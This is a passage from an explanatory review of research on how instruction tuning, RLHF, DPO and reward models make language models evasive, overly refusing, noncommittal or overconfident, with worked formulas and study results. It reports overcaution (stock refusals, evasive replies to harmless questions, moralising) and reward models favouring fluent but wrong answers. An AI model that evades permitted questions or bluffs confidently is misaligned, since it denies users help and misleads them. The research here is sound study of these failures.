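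The comparisons involve models from 2025 or earlier, and both reasoning models started from models that developers had already tuned. The comparisons show that later stages of training can undo abstention learned in earlier ones, but they do not measure the total change from a base model to a reasoning model.

### Harmful requests

Base models refuse harmful requests too. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a tuned version of each. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the tuned models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

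Tuning nearly doubled how often models refused requests they were meant to refuse, without changing how often they refused other requests. This is evidence against the idea that tuning makes models generally reluctant. But the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They would have counted "There is no one answer to this question" as compliance, so the 3% refusal rate is weak evidence of how often models answer evasively.

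Refusals by recent base models could come from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. This can't explain why LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, because its web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Tuning LLaMA 1 to produce Vicuna changed both the rate of refusal and the style, which went from typically short and blunt to long and moralising.

### Moral dilemmas

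Vanessa Cheung and colleagues at University College London found that tuned models favour inaction more strongly than people do. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The study, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), compared human participants with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

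One set of scenarios concerned making a personal sacrifice to help others, for example by keeping a job you hate but that helps many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on the study.

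The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose a model is asked whether you should leave an important call to help your roommate, and separately whether you should stay on the call. If it answers consistently, its rates of "yes" to the two questions add up to 100%. If it answers "yes" 40% of the time to the first and 35% to the second, the total is 25 points short because the model answers "no" too often.

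Rewording everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. This comparison is the most direct evidence that tuning moves a model away from recommending action.

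Saying "no" is not evasive, though, because it takes a position. A model that says "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it has taken two contradictory positions. A user who asks only once gets what looks like a firm judgement and can't tell that the opposite wording would have reversed it. A noncommittal reply would at least have shown that the model had no stable view.

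Later work disputes what the "no" bias means. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) attributes it to the form of the question rather than to any shift in moral judgement, and offers a simple model of such effects:

$$P=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for reward models. θ can be read as the model's underlying lean towards one option, $m$ is how strongly the framing affects it, and $s$ sets how sharply the lean turns into a decision. The sign in front of $m$ depends on the framing.

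With $m=0.5$ and $s=1$, a model with no lean ($\theta=0$) picks the option 62% of the time under one framing and 38% under the other, a gap of 24 points. A model with a strong lean ($\theta=3$) picks it 97% and 92% of the time, a gap of about 5 points. The same sensitivity to wording therefore looks like a large bias on balanced dilemmas and a small one on easy cases. Anyone comparing a base model with its tuned version would need to check whether tuning changed $m$ or only how strongly the model leans.

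Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up.

The preference for inaction is harder to attribute to a habit of answering "no". *OMIT the Action* (2026) presents each dilemma in two frames, one asking about acting and the other about not acting. It counts omission bias only when a model answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, choosing inaction both times, so a model that always answers "no" would not qualify. All eight models in the benchmark showed the bias, although its size varied widely. Prompts that encouraged a model to consider moral principles before answering reduced it.

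Wording may therefore explain much of the "no" bias, but it does not explain all of the preference for inaction. The objection also does not explain why models are sensitive to wording. If base models are less sensitive to it, tuning could have produced the "no" bias without changing any moral judgement.

### Skipping hard puzzles

One informal experiment seems to show evasion directly. A forum user gave several chatbots 20 very hard maths puzzles, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The chatbots could also skip up to ten puzzles for no points, so skipping could never raise their score. Most of them still skipped two or three, while a base Llama model skipped none.

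The user concluded that RLHF had taught the chatbots to avoid the discomfort of being wrong. This is weak evidence. The comparison included only one base model, and a base model may answer everything because it has not learned to follow instructions about skipping, not because it has better judgement. The user also gave typical results instead of full counts.

Skipping also made little difference to the score. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each puzzle it skips, three skips lower its expected score by only 0.03 points. A commenter suggested that the chatbots used some of the skips only because the prompt offered them. The user replied that the chatbots had skipped the puzzles they rated hardest. That is evidence against purely arbitrary skipping, but it fits other explanations, such as the chatbots assuming that wrong answers were penalized, as they are in many quizzes. Since the rules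 allowed skipping, a chatbot that skipped a puzzle it couldn't solve was abstaining openly, and skipping would have been evasive only if the chatbot could have given the answer.

### How the prompt changes the comparison

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a bare question with more questions. Researchers have to format the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation, and the choice of format can completely change the result.

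The experiment on harmful requests shows how much the prompt can affect a base model's answers. Qwen's base model worked with its chat version's template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so the researchers had to change the template. They later tested another base model, Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests when a plain label marked the user's turn. When they added an introduction describing a chat with a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming that it did not understand or could not help.

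The base model's refusal rate was 13% with the first prompt and 100% with the second, and neither figure is its true rate. The first prompt gives little information about who is answering, while the second describes a character much like the one that tuning produces. Tuning would therefore appear to create most refusals if the base model were tested with the first prompt, and none if it were tested with the second.

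This matters even more for questions about the model itself. If a base model continues an interview in which someone asks "What is your favourite colour?", it will probably name a colour, because it is writing a line for a character and people in interviews usually name one. A tuned model that replies "I don't have one" may look more reserved, but it is answering a different question, because it is describing an AI system.

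The scoring method can also bias the comparison. A program that searches for "I'm sorry" will miss a base model's refusals when they use other words, which makes tuning seem to add more refusals than it does. A judge that counts any reply without a definite answer as an abstention will include a base model's off-topic replies, which makes tuning seem to remove abstentions that the base model never made.

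A fair test of evasion would give a base model and its tuned version the same harmless questions in several formats, including at least one that both can follow. It would also label each reply as an answer, an abstention, an evasion or off-topic text. If the tuned model evades more often in every format, tuning is the likely cause. If the gap disappears once the base model's prompt describes a polite assistant, the base model had already learned from its pretraining text that polite assistants evade, and tuning only made that character the default.

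## How do example answers and human ratings teach evasion?

Developers can teach a model to evade by training it on evasive example answers, or by rewarding evasive replies that raters preferred to direct ones. The evidence for both is much stronger for hostile and sensitive prompts than for harmless questions like the one about bugs. Ratings can also make a model less evasive, because reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound sure.

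### Stock replies among the example answers

Public tuning datasets contain thousands of refusals for a model to imitate. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) searched several instruction-tuning and RLHF datasets to find out what kinds there are. They started from a few known refusals, looked for replies with a similar meaning, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the process. One of eight annotators then recorded the reason for the refusal in each of 8,650 request-reply pairs, starting from a label GPT-4o suggested.

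The researchers use "refusal" broadly, to cover both "should not" refusals, which concern matters such as law and privacy, and "cannot" refusals, which cite a missing skill, missing information or a false premise in the question. Many of the "cannot" refusals are abstentions. One "cannot" category, "Missing Identity", covers replies in which the assistant declines because it has no opinions or preferences. The researchers define it with the question "What is your favorite color?" and the reply "As an AI, I do not have personal preferences or favorite colors." This example illustrates the category and doesn't show how often those words occur in the data.

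That disclaimer is a fair reply to a question about colours, but it would be evasive if a user pasted in two paragraphs and asked which was clearer. The model can compare the paragraphs without having personal tastes.

More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between the public and various chatbots. Only 27 came from the dataset of answers that employees of the software company Databricks wrote to train the Dolly model. The difference is partly due to size, since the Dolly dataset has only about 15,000 examples. Even so, a developer who tunes a model on chatbot transcripts trains it to imitate an older chatbot's refusals, including their wording.

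Many of the refusals gave no reason. When four annotators labelled the same 501 cases, chosen for variety, all four chose the same category in only 27% of them. Training on a bare "I can't help with that" gives a model little evidence about which feature of the request made refusal appropriate.

These counts don't show what share of tuning data consists of refusals, because the search was designed to find them. Some developers of public datasets also remove refusals. More importantly, von Recum and colleagues left out replies that fail to answer without openly declining, such as "There is no one answer to this question." Their work is therefore evidence that tuning data contains stock disclaimers, but not that it contains noncommittal answers to simple questions.

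Even a small share of stock replies can have a large effect at temperature 0. Suppose a dataset contains 100 requests for a choice, such as "Which film should I watch tonight?" Twenty of the answers begin with "As an AI". The other 80 name a film, and no other opening word appears more than ten times. A model that matches these proportions will begin with "As" 20% of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0, because the direct answers divide the remaining 80% among many opening words.

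### Ratings that asked only about harm

The clearest case of ratings teaching evasion is the assistant in Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to its models and compare two replies at each turn. In conversations about helpfulness, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In conversations about harm, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, and Anthropic trained the reward model to score the other reply higher.

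"I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so a worker following the second instruction will nearly always pick the other reply as the worse one. Anthropic's researchers thought that such a reply was probably enough to score very well on hostile prompts. They also expected it to be easier to learn than helpfulness, since the model only has to recognise a harmful request.

Early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, not just to hostile prompts, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Consistent with this, the model's replies to hostile prompts scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its replies to requests for help scored in the ordinary range. Using more requests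 for help during RLHF partly solved the problem.

Asking workers to pick the more harmful reply also tended to make conversations worse with every turn, because each one continued from the reply the worker had picked. After the first turn, the data contained little guidance on how to reply well to a hostile message. The researchers wanted a model that behaved like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the user out of it, but their data mostly taught it what to avoid.

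Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed their assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. The paper reported that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could also keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation, presumably even when the user had moved on to something harmless.

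Anthropic's two accounts of the instruction differ. Bai and colleagues wrote that workers had chosen the more harmless reply, and added in a footnote that asking for the more harmful one may also have contributed. The two instructions should produce the same label for a single comparison, because picking the worse reply marks the other as better, but the conversation continues from a different reply under each. Under both instructions, a harmless reply could be marked as better even if it was useless to the user.

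### What Constitutional AI changed

Constitutional AI was partly an attempt to remove this evasiveness. In its first stage, a model tuned only for helpfulness answers a hostile prompt, criticises its own answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then tune a base model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. They found the rewritten answers were rarely evasive, because the model usually discussed the sensitive topic instead of ending the conversation.

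In the second stage, a language model judges harm in place of the crowdworkers. It compares two replies using one of 16 principles, and its choices become preference data. Under one principle, the model picks the less harmful reply by choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The final reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

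Bai and colleagues described the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive". They supported this with sample replies, not with a measured rate.

The researchers also changed the instruction to human raters, but this can't have caused the improvement. They told crowdworkers comparing the finished models to prefer a thoughtful and transparent reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They used this instruction only in these comparison tests, so no model was trained on the resulting judgements. The reward model for the older kind of assistant was trained on comparisons made under the old instruction, which probably led it to reward evasion.

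The older kind of assistant's harmlessness scores fell late in its training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that raters, following the new instruction, marked it down for this. Anthropic had also hired raters through a different company for these tests, so any comparison with the scores in the earlier paper reflects a change of raters as well as the new instruction.

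It is less clear which part of the new training made the assistant less evasive. The harmlessness labels now came from a model that followed written principles, but the starting point for RLHF had also changed. The older kind of assistant started from a base model, while the new one had already been trained on rewritten answers that were rarely evasive. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to start from the same tuned model and change only the labels.

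The new assistant no longer evaded questions, but it still used stock phrases. When the researchers trained it for too long, it added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version immediately answered "No" and explained why, then added lengthy stock reassurance.

### Do disagreeing raters favour the middle answer?

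Judging replies by harm alone can explain why models evade hostile prompts, but not why they give noncommittal answers to harmless questions on which people disagree. Perhaps the reward model averages over raters with opposing views, so an answer in the middle scores best, but the mathematics of reward models does not support the simplest version of this idea.

The formula that links a gap in scores to the probability of a preference is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $p$, the formula can be turned round to give the gap between their scores:

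$$p=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_a-r_b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In an invented example, a user asks whether a town should ban fireworks, and the possible replies are "Yes", "It depends" and "No". Half the raters rank them in that order and half in reverse. The half who oppose a ban prefer "It depends" to "Yes", and the other half prefer it to "No". Raters are also evenly split between "Yes" and "No", so all three replies get the same score, and "It depends" gains nothing from being everyone's second choice.

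The result changes if some raters actually prefer the noncommittal reply. Suppose 40% of raters rank the replies in each of the two orders above, and the remaining 20% put "It depends" first and divide evenly between the other two. "It depends" now wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival. Its score is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$$

"It depends" therefore gets the highest score even though 80% of raters preferred a definite answer. This can happen because the ratings from supporters of "Yes" and "No" cancel each other out, so the remaining minority decides the result.

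The way developers filter comparisons can also favour the middle answer. Anthropic let workers record how strong each preference was, then discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. In the earlier case, raters split evenly between the two sides. They might only mildly prefer their own side to "It depends" but strongly prefer "It depends" to the opposing side. If the filter then removes half of the mild preferences, 100 comparisons of "It depends" with "Yes" shrink to 75, of which "It depends" wins 50 and "Yes" wins 25. The middle answer now wins two thirds of the time, and its lead in score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

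The same filter would work against "It depends" if noncommittal replies irritated raters. They would strongly prefer their own side to "It depends" but see little difference between that reply and the opposing side, and "It depends" would lose two thirds of its comparisons. The filter's effect therefore depends on how much raters mind not getting an answer, which probably varies with the subject. Someone who wants a definite view on a film may be relieved to get none on abortion.

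### How a small advantage becomes a habit

A lead of 0.41 means raters prefer the noncommittal reply only 60% of the time. RLHF can turn this slight preference into a much stronger tendency because it makes high-scoring replies more probable rather than matching the share of raters who prefer each one.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability in the reference model, and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

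$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total, so the expression in square brackets must be equal for all replies. Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the fireworks example, suppose the reference model answers "Yes" 45% of the time, "No" 45% and "It depends" 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, the lead of $\ln 1.5$ multiplies the weight of "It depends" by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Its weight rises from 0.10 to about 5.8, while the other two replies keep a combined weight of 0.90. After rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1, the model answers "It depends" about 86% of the time.

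These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on both $\beta$ and the starting point:

| KL weight β | "It depends" after training, from 10% | "It depends" after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 97% |

Example answers and ratings therefore reinforce each other. With the same raters and $\beta=0.1$, the final model gives the noncommittal reply more than twice as often if instruction tuning has already raised that reply's rate from 1% to 10%.

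The formula describes the end point of training, but real training may stop well before it. Anthropic used a KL weight of 0.001 for its 2022 assistant. At that weight, a model that learned to always give a reply it first gave 10% of the time would incur a penalty of about 0.002, far less than a lead of 0.41. The researchers thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary. In a setup like theirs, the length of training limits the drift towards a favoured reply much more than the penalty does.

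### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also increase evasion. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, measured this in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, as well as ordinary friendly ones, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was evasive.

The researchers used supervised tuning, then DPO. In a second version, the supervised stage also included toxic replies that followed a special marker, so the model could produce toxic text on demand. Their method, adversarial DPO, starts from this second version and uses its toxic replies as examples of what to avoid.

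| Training | Evasive on hostile prompts | Evasive in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 35.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, then DPO | 56.0% | 23.7% |
| Supervised tuning with marked toxic replies | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| The same, then DPO | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| The same, then adversarial DPO | 33.9% | 2.7% |

DPO made both versions more evasive, even in conversations where nobody was trying to provoke the model. It also lowered the first version's share of coherent replies in ordinary conversation from 91.3% to 81.5%. But toxic replies to hostile prompts fell from 4.7% to 0.1%.

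Kim and Lee suggest that an evasive reply is a safe compromise. It earns a moderate reward whatever the raters' criteria were, whereas a distinctive reply might resemble the rejected ones. They did not test this explanation separately, and it doesn't follow directly from how DPO works. For each prompt, DPO minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

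Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The formula includes only these two replies, so it does not reward a compromise that is neither of them.

Another of their measurements suggests a different route to evasion. The formula rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected replies, and training can widen that gap even while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The researchers measured how far the probability of preferred replies had moved from the reference model. They called this a KL divergence, but its value for the best DPO model was −2.0, and a true KL divergence can't be negative. It is best read as an average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. On that reading, preferred replies had typically fallen to about 14% of their probability under the reference model, whereas under adversarial DPO they had hardly moved. The lost probability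 must have gone to other replies, and short stock phrases may have gained much of it, but the measurements don't show where it went.

A simpler explanation is that the preference labels came from Llama-2-13B-chat, a tuned assistant that may itself have favoured cautious replies. The researchers acknowledge that labels can carry over a model's biases. Each model was also trained only once. The increase in evasion is large and appears in all four comparisons of a DPO-trained model with its starting point, but the experiment does not establish its cause.

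### Why reward models also favour confidence

The same kind of training can reward bluffing. Anthropic found this when it tested the reward model for its 2022 assistant on comparisons its researchers had written by hand. The model's rankings matched the researchers' 86% of the time. In its three very confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance.

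In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply apologized for not knowing and suggested searching Google, and the researchers considered it the better one. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but made errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors in total. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 of their votes to win. The reward model scored the fluent explanation much higher.

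Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the assistant could have explained the Electoral College correctly. The reward model receives only the text of the reply, so it has to give an evasive "I don't know" and an honest one the same score. The misleading answer was also unusual because a researcher wrote it, whereas the reward model had learned only from model-written text.

Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links. If they don't notice a broken link, they are unlikely to notice a wrong number of electors.

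Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the preference for confidence more directly. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, where one reply in each pair is known to be better, and added confidence scores from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently rated the same reply higher when it had a high confidence score than when it had a low one, whether the reply was good or bad. When the worse reply had a score of 7 to 10 and the better one had a score of 0 to 3, the models rated the worse reply above the better one much more often than before.

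Models also rated their own confidence after answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Their ratings covered a fairly wide range before preference training with RLHF or DPO, but most were near the top of the scale afterward.

Leng and colleagues tested whether the reward model was responsible for the overconfidence by training it further to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. RLHF with this adjusted reward model produced better-calibrated models than RLHF with the original, even when both runs included prompts that asked for a confidence score. On a set of school maths problems, the adjustment reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RLHF. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes some of the overconfidence.

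The experiment is weaker evidence about human raters. Preference data rarely contains numerical confidence scores, so the reward models had little training on the kind of text they were scoring. They may have treated "Confidence: 9" as a mark out of ten for the reply. The experiment also didn't compare a plain claim with a hedged one, such as "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened in 1932", a comparison closer to what raters see in normal conversations.

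### When each pressure should win

Whether ratings favour evasion or bluffing should depend on how often raters find fault with a direct answer. Suppose a rater comparing a direct answer with a non-answer picks the direct one unless it seems wrong or objectionable, which happens with probability $q$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the non-answer then has a lead in score of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The values of $q$ below are invented.

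| What the rater compares with a non-answer | Chance of an objection (q) | Non-answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply to a hostile prompt, judged only on harm | 95% | +2.9 |
| One side's answer to a divisive question | 60% | +0.4 |
| Plausible but wrong answer about an obscure fact | 10% | −2.2 |
| Correct answer to an easy question | 2% | −3.9 |

A rater can easily see that a reply is offensive, but has to look up a minor sculptor's birthplace to see that a reply about it is wrong. This would explain much of the mixed effect of tuning, which leads to more refusals of harmful requests but also more wrong answers to factual questions. Better-informed raters would make bluffing less rewarding, since they would object to more wrong answers but no more correct ones. Raters who worry about causing offence would make evasion more rewarding, even when the direct answer is correct.

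Ratings depend as much on the instruction as on the rater. If Anthropic had asked the same workers to choose the most useful harmless reply to a hostile prompt, they would usually have preferred a reply that explained the objection over "I can't answer that", the kind of reply they had rated higher.

The bug question belongs in the last row of the table. Few raters would object to "Yes, insects are real", so direct comparisons should strongly favour the plain answer. However, OpenAI selected model answers for tuning text-davinci-002 by their individual scores rather than by comparison. A rater who saw nothing wrong with a noncommittal reply might have given it full marks, and it would then have entered the tuning data alongside better answers. But many of those examples are unlikely to have been about whether insects exist. If the model did learn its stock reply from ratings, it probably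 learned it on other questions and carried it over to this one.

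## Why would a model give one stock answer to many unfamiliar questions?

A model that learns a stock reply to some questions won't necessarily give it to others. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers the best-tested explanation of how such a reply could spread. It proposes that a model learns one general response from the training examples whose content it can't use, and later gives that response to unfamiliar questions. Experiments on Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, support this for questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Applying the explanation to "Are bugs real?" takes further assumptions, and other explanations may fit that question better.

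### Learning to guess blind

Suppose the tuning data includes a question about who founded a small town, with the founder's name as the answer. If the base model learned the name in pretraining, tuning only has to train it to give that name when asked. If it didn't, nothing in the question helps it predict the name, but it can still lower its loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. It will learn to produce a plausible name if the answers are usually names, or "I don't know" if that is the usual answer.

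In simplified notation, Kang and colleagues define this fallback answer, $Q^*$, as

$$Q^*=\arg\min_{Q}\;\sum_{i\in U}\ell(Q,s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples. Example $i$ consists of a prompt and a training signal $s_i$, which is a target answer in instruction tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. $Q$ is a candidate set of probabilities for the possible responses, $\ell$ is the loss those probabilities incur on one example, and "arg min" picks the candidate with the lowest total loss. The prompt does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same for every question. The researchers call this result an intelligent "blind guess".

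In instruction tuning, the loss on an example is $-\ln P(\text{target answer})$. A model that can't tell the questions apart minimises its average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the target answers. If half the answers in a set of four-option multiple-choice questions are B and half are C, a model that gives all four letters equal probability has a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 per question. Splitting the probability equally between B and C lowers this to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A model can do better only by working out or memorising which questions have which answer.

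To measure how unfamiliar a question was, the researchers showed the base model a few worked examples and then the question. On TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, they sampled 12 answers and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, they counted it as unfamiliar if the model assigned the correct option a probability below about 70%. The base model would therefore probably have got some of the "unfamiliar" MMLU questions right.

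### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tuned two models on MMLU. In the first model's data, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second model's data had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model approached 25% for each letter, and the second approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

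The second result suggests that only the unfamiliar training examples set the fallback. Half of the training questions were familiar, so a blind guess based on all of them would have given B and C 37.5% each and A and D 12.5% each. The model instead moved towards an even split between B and C, which matches the unfamiliar examples alone.

On TriviaQA, the researchers changed where the words "I don't know" appeared in the training answers:

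| Training answers | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for randomly chosen questions, correct answers for the rest | No change in how often the model said "I don't know" |

The version with randomly placed "I don't know" answers contained as many of them as the version that attached them to unfamiliar questions, so their number can't explain the difference between the two. The stock reply has to appear in training together with content the model can't use. The same process can also lead to bluffing or abstention, depending on the example answers given for questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

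The formula works for reinforcement learning too, where the best blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A blind guess among four options earns on average

$$\tfrac14\times 2+\tfrac34\times(-3)=-1.75$$

A guess has an expected score between −3 and 0. As expected, the models guessed more on unfamiliar MMLU questions when abstaining scored −3, and abstained more when it scored 0.

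The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA, although a blind guess at a quiz question is almost always wrong. If such a guess is right 1% of the time, its average score is −2.95, only 0.05 better than −3. That small advantage was apparently enough for the model to keep guessing.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had tuned these models to abstain on half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA ones. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can determine when a model uses a stock reply it has already learned, but not that they can create one.

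### Reward models and unfamiliar text

Reward models also have a fallback. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, predictions for unfamiliar test answers moved towards 1, even for wrong answers, and when they were all wrong, the predictions moved towards 0.

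A reward model that scores unfamiliar claims highly will reward a language model for inventing them. The researchers compared two reward models for writing short biographies and plot summaries. One was trained on text by GPT-3.5, which may have contained true claims that Llama 2 could not check. The other, which they call a conservative reward model, was trained on Llama 2's own text. Claims on unfamiliar subjects in that text were mostly false, so this model learned to give them low scores. Both were trained on scores that gave 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one.

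| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-trained reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The supervised model, when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. This short reply isn't evasive, because it leaves out details the model didn't have.

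Most reward models for chat assistants learn from preferences instead of true-or-false labels. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested one such model on pairs of summaries. When everything was in English, the model's choice matched people's preference 72.3% of the time. This fell to 70.3% when only the source texts were translated into French, Spanish or German, to 65.7% when only the summaries were translated, and to 64.4% when both were. In another test, which replaced, added or deleted words at random, even completely random source texts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected.

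This reward model seems to have scored a reply largely on the reply itself. If reward models for chat do the same, a polite, balanced paragraph would get roughly its usual score even for a question as odd as the one about bugs. A chat model could then carry a stock reply over from questions where it is appropriate to ones where it isn't. The evidence is indirect, since LeVine and colleagues tested one reward model on one task, and the model's pretraining data probably included all four languages.

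If a reward model gave every reply to an unfamiliar question the same score, the optimal RLHF policy would keep the reference model's probabilities for that question. A stock reply would then have to come from instruction tuning, or from tendencies that RLHF strengthened on other questions.

### Why networks revert to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar pattern in simpler networks. For *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they trained image and text classifiers and tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data. The outputs tended towards a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a network that sorts photographs into categories, that prediction gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training data.

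The researchers traced this to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and adds learned constants called biases. Numbers from familiar inputs stay large because they line up well with the weights, but those from unfamiliar inputs line up less well and shrink from layer to layer, until the biases make up most of the output. When the researchers calculated what a trained network would output if the numbers entering a late layer were all zero, the result closely matched the best constant prediction.

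A network that falls back on a constant output for unfamiliar inputs is cautious only if that output is cautious. In one test, networks could classify an image into one of ten categories, for a reward of 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for 0. Naming the same category for every image earns −3.5 on average, because it is right one time in ten. As noise in the images increased, a network trained to predict these rewards gave predictions that approached −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A classifier trained only to name the right category almost never abstained.

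The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network. In the simpler networks, the constant reflected all the training data, while in Llama 2 it reflected only the unfamiliar part. The Llama 2 experiments measured what the model wrote, not how signals shrank inside it, so the mechanism may not be the same.

### Tests on newer models

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found much the same effect in ordinary tuning data. They took 3,468 questions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and split each answer into separate claims. For every claim that needed knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the base model Qwen 3 4B answered each one twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions got an answer that supported it and at most two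 got an answer that contradicted it. By this measure the base model knew 79% of the claims, so about a fifth of the knowledge in a normal set of example answers was new to it.

Becker and colleagues then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims. If too little was left, they replaced the answer with a statement declining to answer. They call these statements refusals, but most are abstentions in the sense used here. In their most informative experiment, every version of the data had the same 302 abstentions, along with 1,777 ordinary answers. Only the share of known claims in the ordinary answers changed. They tested each tuned model by asking it for biographies of 500 people.

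| Known claims in the ordinary answers | Abstentions out of 500 | Supported claims in the remaining biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
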